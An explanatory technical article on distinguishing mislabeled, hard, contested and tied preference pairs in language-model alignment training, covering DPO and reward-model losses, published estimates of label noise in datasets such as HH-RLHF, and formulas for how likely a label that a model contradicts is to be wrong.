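# Telling mislabeled preference pairs apart from hard ones in alignment training

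## What are mislabeled, hard and contested preference pairs?

A preference pair is a prompt to a language model together with two responses, one recorded as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers train models on thousands of these pairs so that the models produce responses more like the chosen ones. This training is part of alignment, and it comes after a model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. Text alone does not teach a model which responses people want. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

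When a model strongly favors the response marked as rejected, either the label is wrong (the pair is mislabeled), the model is wrong (the pair is hard), or people disagree about which response is better (the pair is contested). Each kind of pair should be handled differently, but the three can look much the same during training.

### Where the pairs come from

To create a preference pair, a developer usually samples two responses to one prompt from a language model and asks someone to pick the better one. The AI company Anthropic built its public dataset HH-RLHF this way, with human annotators judging conversations for helpfulness and harmlessness. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited the dataset in *First-Order In-Context Shapley* and counted 160,800 training pairs.

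Other datasets derive preferences from scores. For HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rate each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and the difference between two ratings gives the preference. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rates each response on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. A widely used version combines these four ratings to label one response per prompt as chosen and another as rejected. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that this forces a choice even when helpfulness and safety conflict.

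A preference label reflects a particular criterion, so it can look wrong to a reader who applies a different one. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares HH-RLHF with PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset whose annotators marked the safer of two responses, which may still be unsafe. An AI filter classified the chosen response as unsafe in 82.2% of 43,452 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. In HH-RLHF, it classified 87.2% of the rejected responses as safe, because "rejected" there tends to mean less helpful. In one HH-RLHF pair, the rejected response declines to give out a senator's home address, and the chosen one is "Sure, what's your question?" Someone training a model to refuse harmful requests would want that label reversed, but it is much less clear that the annotator made a mistake.

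### How a pair trains a model

Most training methods for pairs rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are numbers, called rewards, that represent the quality of responses A and B. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any difference z into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. The formula therefore predicts that about one in eight labels will favor the weaker response when the rewards differ by 2, even if the rewards are exactly right.

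A reward model is a network that learns such numbers from the pairs. It is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score. For each pair, training lowers the loss

−log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where log is the natural logarithm. The difference in brackets is the reward gap. A gap of +2 gives a loss of 0.13, a gap of zero gives 0.69, and a gap of −2, where the reward model ranks the pair against its label, gives 2.13. The developer then uses the finished reward model to score fresh responses, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward responses with high scores.

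Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, leaves out the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, describe it as a standard objective today. Its loss for one pair is

−log sigmoid( β × [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the chosen response (the "winner"), and y_l is the rejected one (the "loser"). π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to response y after prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. Each log-ratio measures how much training has raised or lowered a response's log-probability. The positive constant β sets the scale, and a larger value holds the model closer to the reference. The whole expression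 inside the sigmoid is the implicit reward margin. If β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 15, the margin is 0.1 × (5 + 15) = 2 and the loss is 0.13, as before.

At the first training step the model and the reference are identical, so every pair has a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69, whichever response the model favors. Margins differ only as training goes on, and the pairs with the lowest margins then get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's gradient is weighted by sigmoid(−margin), which is 0.88 at a margin of −2 and 0.12 at +2. They annotate this term "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong", which assumes that the label is right.

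### Mislabeled, hard and contested pairs, and ties

Three invented pairs will serve as examples.

In the multiplication pair, the prompt asks for 17 × 24. The responses are 408 and 418, and 418 is recorded as chosen. Anyone can check that the correct answer is 408. The pair is mislabeled, meaning that its recorded choice is the reverse of what careful judges applying the stated criteria would choose. The senator's address shows why the stated criteria matter. Annotators mislabel pairs through bias as well as by misclicking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists some common biases, including a preference for fluent wrong answers and a tendency to see longer answers as more helpful.

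The prompt in the second pair, the wing pair, asks why air moves faster over the top of an airplane wing than underneath. The rejected response gives the popular explanation, that the upper path is longer and the air must cover it in the same time to rejoin the air below. The chosen response gives the correct account, in which the two streams do not rejoin and the upper air reaches the back edge first, so the pair is correctly labeled. But a model may start out favoring the popular explanation if that explanation appeared far more often in its pretraining text. For that model this is a hard pair, meaning a correctly labeled pair that a given model learns late or not at all. A model with a better grounding in aerodynamics might learn it at once. Hardness therefore depends on both the pair and the model, whereas anyone could establish that the multiplication pair is mislabeled without using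 a model.

The third pair, the tea pair, answers a question about how long to steep green tea. The chosen response is one sentence with a time. The rejected response gives the same time, then adds four paragraphs on water temperature, leaf grades and second infusions. Both are accurate, but some readers want the short answer and others want the long one. This makes the pair contested, meaning that competent people disagree about it for reasons other than error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report a similar real case in *Diverging Preferences*, where annotators split over a 356-word and a 53-word answer to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift.

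A tie is a pair whose responses are about equally good, so either label carries little information. In HH-RLHF, *Elephant in the Room* (2024) found pairs whose chosen and rejected responses were identical, and others so close in quality that people could hardly choose between them. The Bradley–Terry formula represents a tie and an evenly split contested pair in the same way, with equal rewards and a probability of one half. But people don't care which of two near-identical answers a model gives, whereas both camps in the tea pair may care a lot. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe variants of DPO that add the tie as a third possible outcome. These variants help more with ties than with contested pairs.

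Published papers do not always separate these categories. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare two cases. In the first, a user asks to move an appointment to 10 AM and one of the responses moves it to 2 PM. In the second, one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy. They expect annotators to agree on the first and vary on the second, which seems right. But in their mathematics they assume a single true preference behind every label, so an annotator who prefers the empathetic response counts as a source of noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* has a separate entry for "preference ambiguity", but its entry for label noise covers annotators who "make mistakes or disagree". When a paper reports that a dataset is 30% noisy, that figure may therefore include more than one of these categories.

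A contradicted pair is one whose recorded label disagrees with the ranking of some specified model. The term is neutral, so it is useful before anyone knows whether the label or the model is right.

### One symptom, opposite treatments

Suppose all three invented pairs have a margin of −2 partway through DPO training. Each then has a loss of 2.13 and a weight of 0.88, so neither loss nor weight distinguishes them.

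For the multiplication pair, the strong push is harmful because it moves the model toward 418. The label should be reversed, or the pair at least dropped. For the wing pair, the same push is useful because it corrects a misconception. If a developer drops that pair, the misconception stays, and if the developer reverses the label, training reinforces it. It might even be best to give the pair more weight. The tea pair contains no error to fix. Reversing its label would only replace one group's taste with another's, so a gentler push or a record of how the votes divided would represent the evidence better. A tie should get little weight, whichever response is labeled as better.

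A rule that uses only the loss will therefore mishandle some pairs. The method of Cho and colleagues, for example, classifies each pair as clean, flipped or tied, and treats a strongly negative margin as evidence that the label is flipped. On this evidence, it would classify the wing pair as flipped even though the pair is clean. *RLTHF* (2025), which describes a system for sending selected pairs to human annotators, also found that wrong human labels were mixed in with hard-to-annotate pairs when the pairs were ordered by reward.

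A pair with low loss can also be mislabeled. Suppose the annotator of the wing pair had believed the popular explanation and marked it as chosen. The label would be wrong, but the loss would soon be low because the label would match the model's ranking. Looking for pairs where the label contradicts the model's ranking therefore misses errors that people and models share.

### How noisy are public datasets?

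Estimates range from under 2% to nearly 50%. Much of that spread comes from what each one measures.

Several studies report how often people agree on preference pairs. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites earlier agreement rates of 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions. On 300 sampled pairs, *TaP* (2025) found that human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time. AI judges agreed with each other on more than 90%, though models with similar training may also share mistakes. Using individual votes, Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, where four people judge each pair, and in 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They excluded cases in which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Chance-corrected agreement was low, at 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means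 perfect agreement.

Agreement rates don't convert directly into error rates. Two annotators will agree about 75% of the time if each independently errs on 15% of pairs. They will also agree 75% of the time if neither ever errs but people are evenly divided on half of the pairs and agree on the rest, in which case there are no labels to correct.

Fewer studies measure error directly. For *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), three annotators fact-checked 50 chosen answers from a filtered part of HH-RLHF. This measures errors in the answers rather than in the preference labels. A label is still correct if the chosen answer is false but better than the rejected one.

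The largest group of figures measures disagreement with a model:

- *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports that model-based scores matched human choices on about 68% of 5,200 pairs.
- *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 UltraFeedback pairs. Two general-purpose reward models reproduced 73.0% and 74.6% of the labels, and a scorer trained for safety reproduced 45.2%. The labels were the same throughout, so the "noise" moved from about a quarter to over a half with the choice of scorer.
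- Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels at odds with a classifier's predictions. It flagged 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% of HelpSteer, 6.09% of UltraFeedback and 47.77% of SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes.

HH-RLHF has attracted the most attention, and the figures for it show how much depends on the instrument.

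| Figure for HH-RLHF | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over 40% | Chosen answers that human checkers found incorrect (sample of 50) | *Wait, that's not an option* |
| 14.9% | Random training pairs whose label an AI arbitrator faulted | Song and colleagues |
| 18.4% | Random test pairs whose label an AI arbitrator faulted | Song and colleagues |
| 25% | Pairs that a model ranked against the label | *RLTHF* |
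| About 37% | Test pairs on which aligned language models disagreed with the label | Song and colleagues |
| 38.97% | Items that Cleanlab flagged | Pan and colleagues |

The Cleanlab figure is probably the least reliable estimate of reversed labels. It covers 321,600 items, twice the number of training pairs, which suggests that the tool classified each response separately as good or bad. But "chosen" only means better than one particular alternative. A response chosen over a weak alternative can easily be worse than one rejected in favor of a strong alternative, and a classifier that scores single responses would flag both as mislabeled.

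The arbitrator's figures are a closer measure of mislabeling, because its task was to find inverted labels. It compared each pair with a similar pair that seemed to contradict it, and judged which of the two, if either, was mislabeled. But the arbitrator is also a model, and its verdicts depend on which model is used. When Song and colleagues gave the audited test pairs to arbitrators from three different companies, any two of them agreed on 60% to 68% of the pairs, and all three agreed on 48%. The arbitrators differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong.

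## What does it mean that a model prefers the rejected response?

Papers on preference training measure a model's preference between two responses in at least three ways, which can give conflicting results for the same pair. A claim that a pair is contradicted must therefore specify the measurement, the model and, if the model is still in training, the training step.

### Likelihood, implicit reward margin and reward gap

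The simplest measurement is raw likelihood. A researcher runs both responses through the reference model, sums the log-probabilities of the tokens in each, and compares the totals. This needs no preference training, so it is a common way to measure a model's prior. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "ranking accuracy" for the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher likelihood.

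The implicit reward margin reflects only changes since DPO began, so it starts at zero for every pair and cannot express a prior at all. A simple identity connects it to likelihood:

log( π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x) ) = log( π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) + margin / β

The left side shows how the model in training ranks the two responses by likelihood. The first term on the right is the reference model's ranking. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes this term as a constant offset for each pair, so training can outweigh it but cannot change it.

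The reward gap comes from a separate reward model, often built on a different base model and trained on different data, so the language model in training may rank the pair the other way.

The wing pair from the previous section, whose rejected response gives the popular but wrong explanation, illustrates this. Suppose DPO with β = 0.1 has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 15.

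| Measurement | Chosen | Rejected | Difference | Label contradicted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −120 | −90 | −30 | Yes |
| Log-probability, after DPO | −115 | −105 | −10 | Yes |
| Implicit reward, after DPO | +0.5 | −1.5 | +2 | No |
| Score from a separate reward model | 0.4 | 1.1 | −0.7 | Yes |

By the margin, the model has learned this pair well, with a loss of only 0.13. By likelihood, it still favors the popular explanation.

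In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed an extreme case of this in practice. They trained a small model, Pythia-1B, on pairs about Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. The chosen response was always such a route and the rejected one never was. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, yet the model could not generate a single correct route. They explained this by proving that the implicit reward can separate right from wrong answers even if training raises the probability of right answers by no more than a constant factor, so a probability that starts tiny can stay tiny.

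Razin and colleagues also compared implicit rewards with ordinary reward models trained from the same language models on the same UltraFeedback pairs with the same loss. The implicit rewards depended more on the particular tokens in a response. They usually did worse when the test responses were paraphrases or translations, but did as well or better on mathematics and code. The two methods can therefore rank a new pair differently even when trained on identical labels.

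The differences are larger between models from different developers. On the benchmark *RMGAP* (2026), the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Tulu 3 model with 8 billion parameters ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, while a Skywork reward model of similar size ranked 70.0% correctly, so the two must disagree on more than 14% of the pairs.

### How length distorts likelihood

Every token in a response adds a negative number to its log-probability, so long responses tend to have low totals whatever their quality. In the tea pair, some readers want the one-sentence answer and others want the four extra paragraphs. Suppose the short answer has 15 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.2, and the long one has 300 tokens with an average of −0.9. The totals are −18 and −270, so summed likelihood favors the short answer by an enormous factor, while the per-token average favors the long one. Neither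 comparison is much evidence of which answer is better.

Chen and colleagues give an example from HH-RLHF in which a user who has been asking about VPN services decides to check one on a review site. The chosen response is a long paragraph of further advice, and the rejected response is "You're welcome." The reference model, Pythia 2.8B, gave the rejected response a log-probability 457.6 higher than the chosen one. Most of that gap must come from length, because each additional token lowers a response's total log-probability and the rejected response has only two words.

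Averaging log-probability over tokens is the obvious way to correct for length, but researchers disagree about what the average means. Chen and colleagues report it but warn that nobody knows how to sample from a length-normalized model, so a ranking based on it may not matter in practice. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) argue in *SimPO* that the average is close to what guides generation, and they base a training method on it. For spotting bad labels, the average is probably less misleading than the sum when lengths differ a lot, though predictable boilerplate raises it.

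The implicit reward margin cancels much of this distortion, because a long response has a low log-probability under both the trained model and the reference model. Some of it remains. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.1, a 300-token response gains 30 and a 15-token response gains 1.5.

### Does preference training correct the prior?

In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested a range of open models and found that most of the preference-tuned ones had ranking accuracy below 60% on common datasets. They had expected preference training to produce high ranking accuracy. They also reported figures for Tulu 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, before and after DPO.

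| Dataset | Summed likelihood, before → after DPO | Per-token average, before → after DPO | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (test) | 46.7% → 46.1% | 51.8% → 51.4% | 50% |
| SHP (test) | 23.4% → 23.4% | 44.4% → 45.3% | 50% |
| Alpaca Farm | 41.9% → 42.1% | 53.2% → 53.4% | 50% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | 77.8% → 77.7% | 94.3% → 94.4% | 50% |
| UltraFeedback | 1.3% → 1.6% | 2.9% → 2.7% | 4.2% |

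The very low accuracies in the UltraFeedback row were measured with a much stricter test than the others. Each prompt has four responses, and Chen and colleagues counted a model as correct only if it put all four in the right order. Random guessing would get the order right about once in 24 attempts. In the SHP row, averaging over tokens nearly doubles the accuracy, which shows how much response length matters. In every row, accuracy changes by less than one percentage point after DPO, which is within sampling error for 1,000 examples per dataset.

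They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with DPO, using three random seeds for each, and tracked which of 1,000 training pairs each model ranked correctly by likelihood. The loss fell steadily, but when the validation loss reached its lowest point, where a developer would normally stop training, the Pythia model they describe in detail had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Training had mostly widened the margins of pairs already in the right order.

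Two things complicate this result. "Wrongly" here means against the recorded label, and an AI arbitrator faulted about 15% of HH-RLHF's training labels, so some of the uncorrected pairs should have stayed uncorrected. Ranking accuracy is also a poor guide to the quality of what a model writes. Chen and colleagues found that it rose early in training along with win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline's, but later win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

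The under-10% figure comes from a single training dataset, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. The closest independent check is by Meng and colleagues, who examined the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO-trained model ranked correctly by implicit reward. The average log-likelihood ranked almost half of those pairs the other way. This confirms the mismatch between margin and likelihood on a second dataset, with ordinary pairwise scoring, but they did not count how many rankings training corrected.

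Later papers that cite this work sometimes fail to distinguish the measurements. The wrong rankings that DPO failed to correct were likelihood rankings, but *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) says that DPO often fails to correct those "made by the implicit reward model prior to training". Every implicit reward is zero before training, so the implicit reward model doesn't rank any responses then.

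### How far the loss has to fall

Chen and colleagues explain the shortage of corrections with a theorem that takes only a few lines to derive. Let c be the reference model's log-ratio in favor of the rejected response:

c = log( π_ref(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) )

Substituting c into the DPO loss gives

loss = −log sigmoid( β × [ log( π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x) ) + c ] )

The model in training ranks the pair correctly when the log-ratio inside the brackets is at least zero. The whole bracket is then at least c, and the margin is at least βc. Since the loss falls as the margin rises, the ranking is correct exactly when

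loss ≤ −log sigmoid(βc)

The table below gives the thresholds for β = 0.1. The last column is the pair's gradient weight, sigmoid(−margin), at the point where the ranking changes.

| c | Loss needed for a correct ranking | Gradient weight at that loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 30 (the wing pair above) | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

Every pair starts at a loss of 0.693. For a pair with c = 50, the loss has to fall to about a hundredth of that before the ranking changes. By then the pair's gradient weight is about one seventy-fifth of its starting value, so it has very little effect on training. For the VPN pair, with c = 457.6, the loss would have to fall to about 10^−20.

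The theorem applies equally to correct and incorrect labels. In the multiplication pair, where 418 is wrongly recorded as better than 408, both responses are a few tokens long, so c is likely to be small. If the reference model assigns 408 about 150 times the probability of 418, c is about 5, and a loss of 0.474 is enough to make the model favor the wrong answer. When responses are short, training can easily correct a wrong ranking or corrupt a right one. A long pair can have a large c just because of its length, and its likelihood ranking may never change, whether the label is right or wrong.

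A better optimizer would not remove the influence of the prior entirely. Chen and colleagues also work out where perfect training would end up if a share α of people preferred the chosen response:

log( π*(y_w | x) / π*(y_l | x) ) = −c + (1/β) × log( α / (1 − α) )

Here π* is the perfectly trained model. If people split evenly, the last term is zero and the reference model's ranking doesn't change. If three quarters of them prefer the chosen response and β is 0.1, the term is 11, which reverses that ranking only when c is below 11. So on a contested pair, a model can keep favoring the rejected response even when DPO has trained it perfectly. This explains little of the low accuracy in the table above. On Alpaca Farm, which records individual votes, the formula gives the DPO-trained Tulu 2 an ideal accuracy of 91% to 100%, depending on β, but Chen and colleagues measured 42%, so real training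 falls far short of the ideal.

### What sets DPO's gradient weight

Every margin starts at zero, so every pair starts with a gradient weight of one half, whether c is −50, 0 or 50. Training therefore does not initially push harder on pairs that contradict the prior. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also starts its analysis of DPO with equal weights, which shrink as margins grow.

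The prior can still affect the update through the size of the gradients. The weight multiplies the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus the gradient of the rejected response's. Unlikely tokens tend to produce larger gradients than likely ones, so two pairs with equal weights can change the model by different amounts. When the two responses are identical, as in some HH-RLHF ties, the gradients cancel and the pair has no effect, even though its weight is one half.

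After the first step, the weights begin to separate. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) derive that when a single clean pair is trained alone, its margin keeps growing, but only logarithmically with training time, so its weight shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to time.

Real pairs share one set of parameters, so each update also moves the margins of other pairs. Xu and colleagues derive an equation in which the rate of change of one pair's margin is a sum over all the pairs in the dataset. Each pair in the sum contributes its weight times the overlap between its gradient and the gradient of the pair whose margin is changing. The overlap is positive when an update that helps one pair also helps the other, and negative when it hurts the other.

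This explains why mislabeled and hard pairs come to look alike. Suppose the model trains on the multiplication pair along with hundreds of correctly labeled arithmetic pairs. Their updates favor correct products, which lowers the margin of a pair that rewards 418. For the wing pair, few other pairs are likely to reward the correct account of airflow, and some may reward familiar-sounding explanations like the popular one. The margins of both pairs stay near zero or turn negative, so their weights stay near one half or above while the weights of ordinary pairs shrink.

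A small group of pairs can then have a large influence on training. If 95% of pairs have reached a margin of +3, each has a weight of 0.047. If the other 5% are at −2, each has a weight of 0.88, and together they make up about half of the total weight.

Xu and colleagues also calculate where this process settles when a fraction ε of labels is reversed at random. The margin stops growing at log((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 2.2 when one label in ten is wrong. A correctly labeled pair then has a weight of 0.1, and an otherwise similar pair with a reversed label has a margin of −2.2 and a weight of 0.9. There are nine correct labels for each wrong one, so their total effects on the margin cancel. After they fitted one constant on clean data, the prediction was off by about 8% in their experiments with deliberately reversed labels. The calculation assumes that reversed pairs otherwise resemble the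 clean ones and that the model cannot memorize them individually. A hard pair that few other pairs resemble satisfies neither assumption, but it can also have a weight of 0.9.

### Competing definitions of a difficult pair

Because papers measure preference differently, they also define "difficult" differently. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, use two definitions. The first is high held-out loss. They train models with DPO on half of a dataset, calculate the loss on the other half, and average over three repetitions. The second is late learning, where a pair counts as learned at the first step after which its margin stays above 0.4. They measure this on held-out pairs too, so that the order in which a model sees its training data does not affect the result.

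*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) treats a pair as easy when a separate reward model gives a large reward gap in either direction. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the implicit reward instead. *FocalPO* gives less weight to pairs with negative margins during training, which it treats as the ones a model has difficulty ranking. Chen and colleagues call a pair hard to learn when c is large.

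The table compares how these definitions would treat a clearly mislabeled pair that the model ranks correctly, a correctly labeled pair that the model confidently gets wrong, and a tie.

| Definition of difficult | Mislabeled pair | Hard pair | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| High held-out loss | Difficult | Difficult | In between |
| Late learning (held-out) | Difficult | Difficult | Often difficult |
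| Small reward gap, ignoring sign | Easy | Easy | Difficult |
| Negative margin | Difficult | Difficult | Could go either way |
| Large c | Depends on length | Depends on length | Depends on length |

Four of the five can pick out a mislabeled pair, at least when length does not interfere, but none of them can tell it from a hard pair. The small reward gap is the one that fails to pick out mislabeled pairs. If a reward model scores 408 far above 418, the gap for the multiplication pair is large and negative, and a rule that ignores the sign will classify the pair as easy. *Margin Adaptive DPO* notes that pairs with very large negative gaps "may be mislabeled or adversarial", and it gives them the ordinary DPO loss instead of an adjusted weight.

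Agreement between two of these measures adds little evidence about whether the label is correct. Gao and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 between held-out loss and late learning across four models. Both measures are functions of the same margin, so a pair that scores high on one will usually score high on the other, whether the label or the model is wrong.

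## How much can one label and one disagreeing model prove?

If a preference pair has a right answer and a model's ranking disagrees with the recorded label, either the model or the label is wrong. Which is more likely to be wrong depends on their error rates.

### The chance that a contradicted label is wrong

Let e be the share of labels that are wrong, and a the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly. Assume for now that labels and model err independently. They disagree when the label is wrong and the model right, which happens on a share ea of pairs, or when the label is right and the model wrong, which happens on a share (1 − e)(1 − a). The probability that a contradicted label is wrong is therefore

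p = ea / ( ea + (1 − e)(1 − a) )

If 200 of 1,000 pairs have wrong labels, e = 0.2. A model with 70% accuracy contradicts 140 of the wrong labels and 240 of the right ones, so p, the share of contradicted labels that are wrong, is 140/380, or 37%. A model with 90% accuracy contradicts 180 wrong labels and 80 right ones, so p rises to 180/260, or 69%.

| Label error rate | Model accuracy 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
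|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 17% | 32% | 50% |
| 10% | 21% | 31% | 50% | 68% |
| 20% | 37% | 50% | 69% | 83% |
| 30% | 50% | 63% | 79% | 89% |

The formula exceeds one half only when a is greater than 1 − e, that is, when the model is more accurate than the labels on pairs of that kind. This makes sense because reversing every contradicted label would replace the labels with the model's rankings, which would improve the dataset only if those rankings were more accurate.

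*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) provides figures for real labels and models on four datasets that record whether a text is consistent with its source. An ensemble of four language models relabeled 160 examples from each dataset, and two experts judged every disagreement without seeing either label. The shares below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Dataset | Correct labels | Correct model answers | Contradicted labels that were wrong |
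|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | 79% | 87% | 62% |
| MNBM | 83% | 78% | 43% |
| VitaminC | 92% | 91% | 46% |
| PAWS | 94% | 84% | 28% |

BEGIN was the only dataset where the models were more accurate than the labels, and the only one where most of the labels they contradicted were wrong. The last column is rough because it rests on 28 to 63 disagreements per dataset. The experts also assumed that every label the models agreed with was correct, which inflates both accuracy columns equally.

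If the model gives a probability instead of a bare ranking, the calculation can use it. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, write the probability that a label is correct as

qη / ( qη + (1 − q)(1 − η) )

where q is the model's probability that the chosen response is better and η is the annotator's reliability, or 1 − e. With η at 0.8, the label has a 37% chance of being wrong when q is 0.3, 69% when q is 0.1, and 92% when q is 0.02.

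The accuracy of these figures depends on the model's calibration. Cao and colleagues prove that their method recovers an annotator's true reliability if the model is perfectly calibrated, but they warn that a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence. Such a model could also give correct labels low confidence, as in the wing pair, where the label is right but the model favors a popular misconception. If the model gives the correct account a 2% chance, the formula gives a 92% chance that the label is wrong.

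### What single labels leave open

The formula requires e and a, but a developer usually knows neither and can't calculate them from the disagreement rate alone. A model with 90% accuracy disagrees with 26% of labels when 20% of them are wrong, and so does a model with 80% accuracy when 10% of them are wrong. But p is 69% in the first case and 31% in the second.

Measuring the model's accuracy against the same labels doesn't help, because that only measures agreement, which is 74% in both cases. A developer who mistook 74% for the model's accuracy in the first dataset would calculate p as 42% instead of 69%.

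A larger dataset doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose 70% of the labels on a large set of similar pairs favor the more concise response. The concise response might always be better, with 30% of labels wrong. It might also be better in 75% of pairs, with 10% of labels wrong, or in 70% of pairs, with every label right. More labels of the same kind would measure the 70% more precisely but wouldn't help us choose between these explanations. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) make the general point in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparisons encode only how often one response beats another in a given context, regardless of what process produced the labels.

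*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) proves that one noisy label per example is not enough to separate true answers from label errors without further assumptions. For a choice between two options, the paper's condition requires at least three labels per example.

Methods that work with single labels therefore have to assume something. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) shows this with a model that gives every label a reliability between 0 and 1. In that model, a solution that trusts all the labels fits the data as well as one that trusts the reverse of every label. The paper breaks the tie with a penalty for distrusting labels, which amounts to assuming that most labels are right. That assumption is reasonable for most datasets, but it doesn't help much in judging a particular pair.

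### What breaks the calculation

**Shared errors.** People and models can make the same mistakes, for example by preferring longer answers. If s is the share of pairs on which both are wrong, then

p = (e − s) / ( e + (1 − a) − 2s )

Suppose 20% of labels are wrong (e = 0.2) and the model is right on 90% of pairs (a = 0.9). If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 2% of pairs (s = 0.02), and the label is wrong in 69% of disagreements (p = 69%). If s is 0.08 instead, p rises to 86%, because most of the model's mistakes now coincide with label errors and produce no disagreement. With a = 0.7, raising s from 0.06 to 0.15 lowers p from 37% to 25%. Sharing more errors moves p further from one half but never across it, so the break-even rule still holds. However, shared errors leave more wrong labels among the pairs on which model and label agree. In the 90% example, raising s from 0.02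 to 0.08 increases the share of wrong labels among those pairs from 2.7% to 9.3%.

Shared errors also make extra opinions less informative than they look. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who picks a longer but worse response, after which judges with the same bias confirm the choice. Suppose a label has a 20% chance of being wrong and two judges with 90% accuracy support it. If their errors are independent, the chance falls to 0.3%. If a bias toward length would have produced both verdicts whether or not the label was right, the chance stays at 20%. Yang and colleagues prove that under a persistent shared bias, updating as if judgments were independent can lead to near certainty in a wrong label.

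The same applies when several models contradict a label. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which by a standard variance formula makes them worth about 1.4 independent judges.

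Choosing models from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. Hossain and colleagues found about the same error correlation across companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations within a company, but also found that more accurate models share more of their errors. When a model supplied the labels, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, the model checking them can make some of the same errors.

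Accuracy varies by topic, and the same three judges averaged only 71% on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. If 20% of labels are wrong, p would be 74% at 92% accuracy and 38% at 71% accuracy. The 71% may understate the judges' accuracy, since errors in the reference labels would count against them.

Average accuracy can mislead when the model is more accurate on some topics than others. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset are about arithmetic, where the model is 95% accurate, and half are about medicine, where it is 65% accurate. If 20% of the labels in each half are wrong, the model's average accuracy of 80% gives a p of 50%, but p is 83% for arithmetic and 32% for medicine. Medicine, where the model is less reliable than the labels, produces 64% of the contradictions.

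A model trained on the labels it is used to check can memorize their errors. Once it has memorized 418 as the answer to 17 × 24 from a mislabeled pair, it no longer disagrees with that label. Scoring only held-out pairs prevents this memorization but does not remove systematic errors. If annotators consistently favor long answers, a model trained on half of the labels will favor long answers in the other half too.

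Luo and colleagues describe how a minority of wrong labels can mislead a model. Suppose the wrong labels fall on exactly the pairs where another criterion, such as length, conflicts with the true one. The labels then follow the other criterion, so DPO learns it, and a correction method that starts from the resulting model tends to stay near it.

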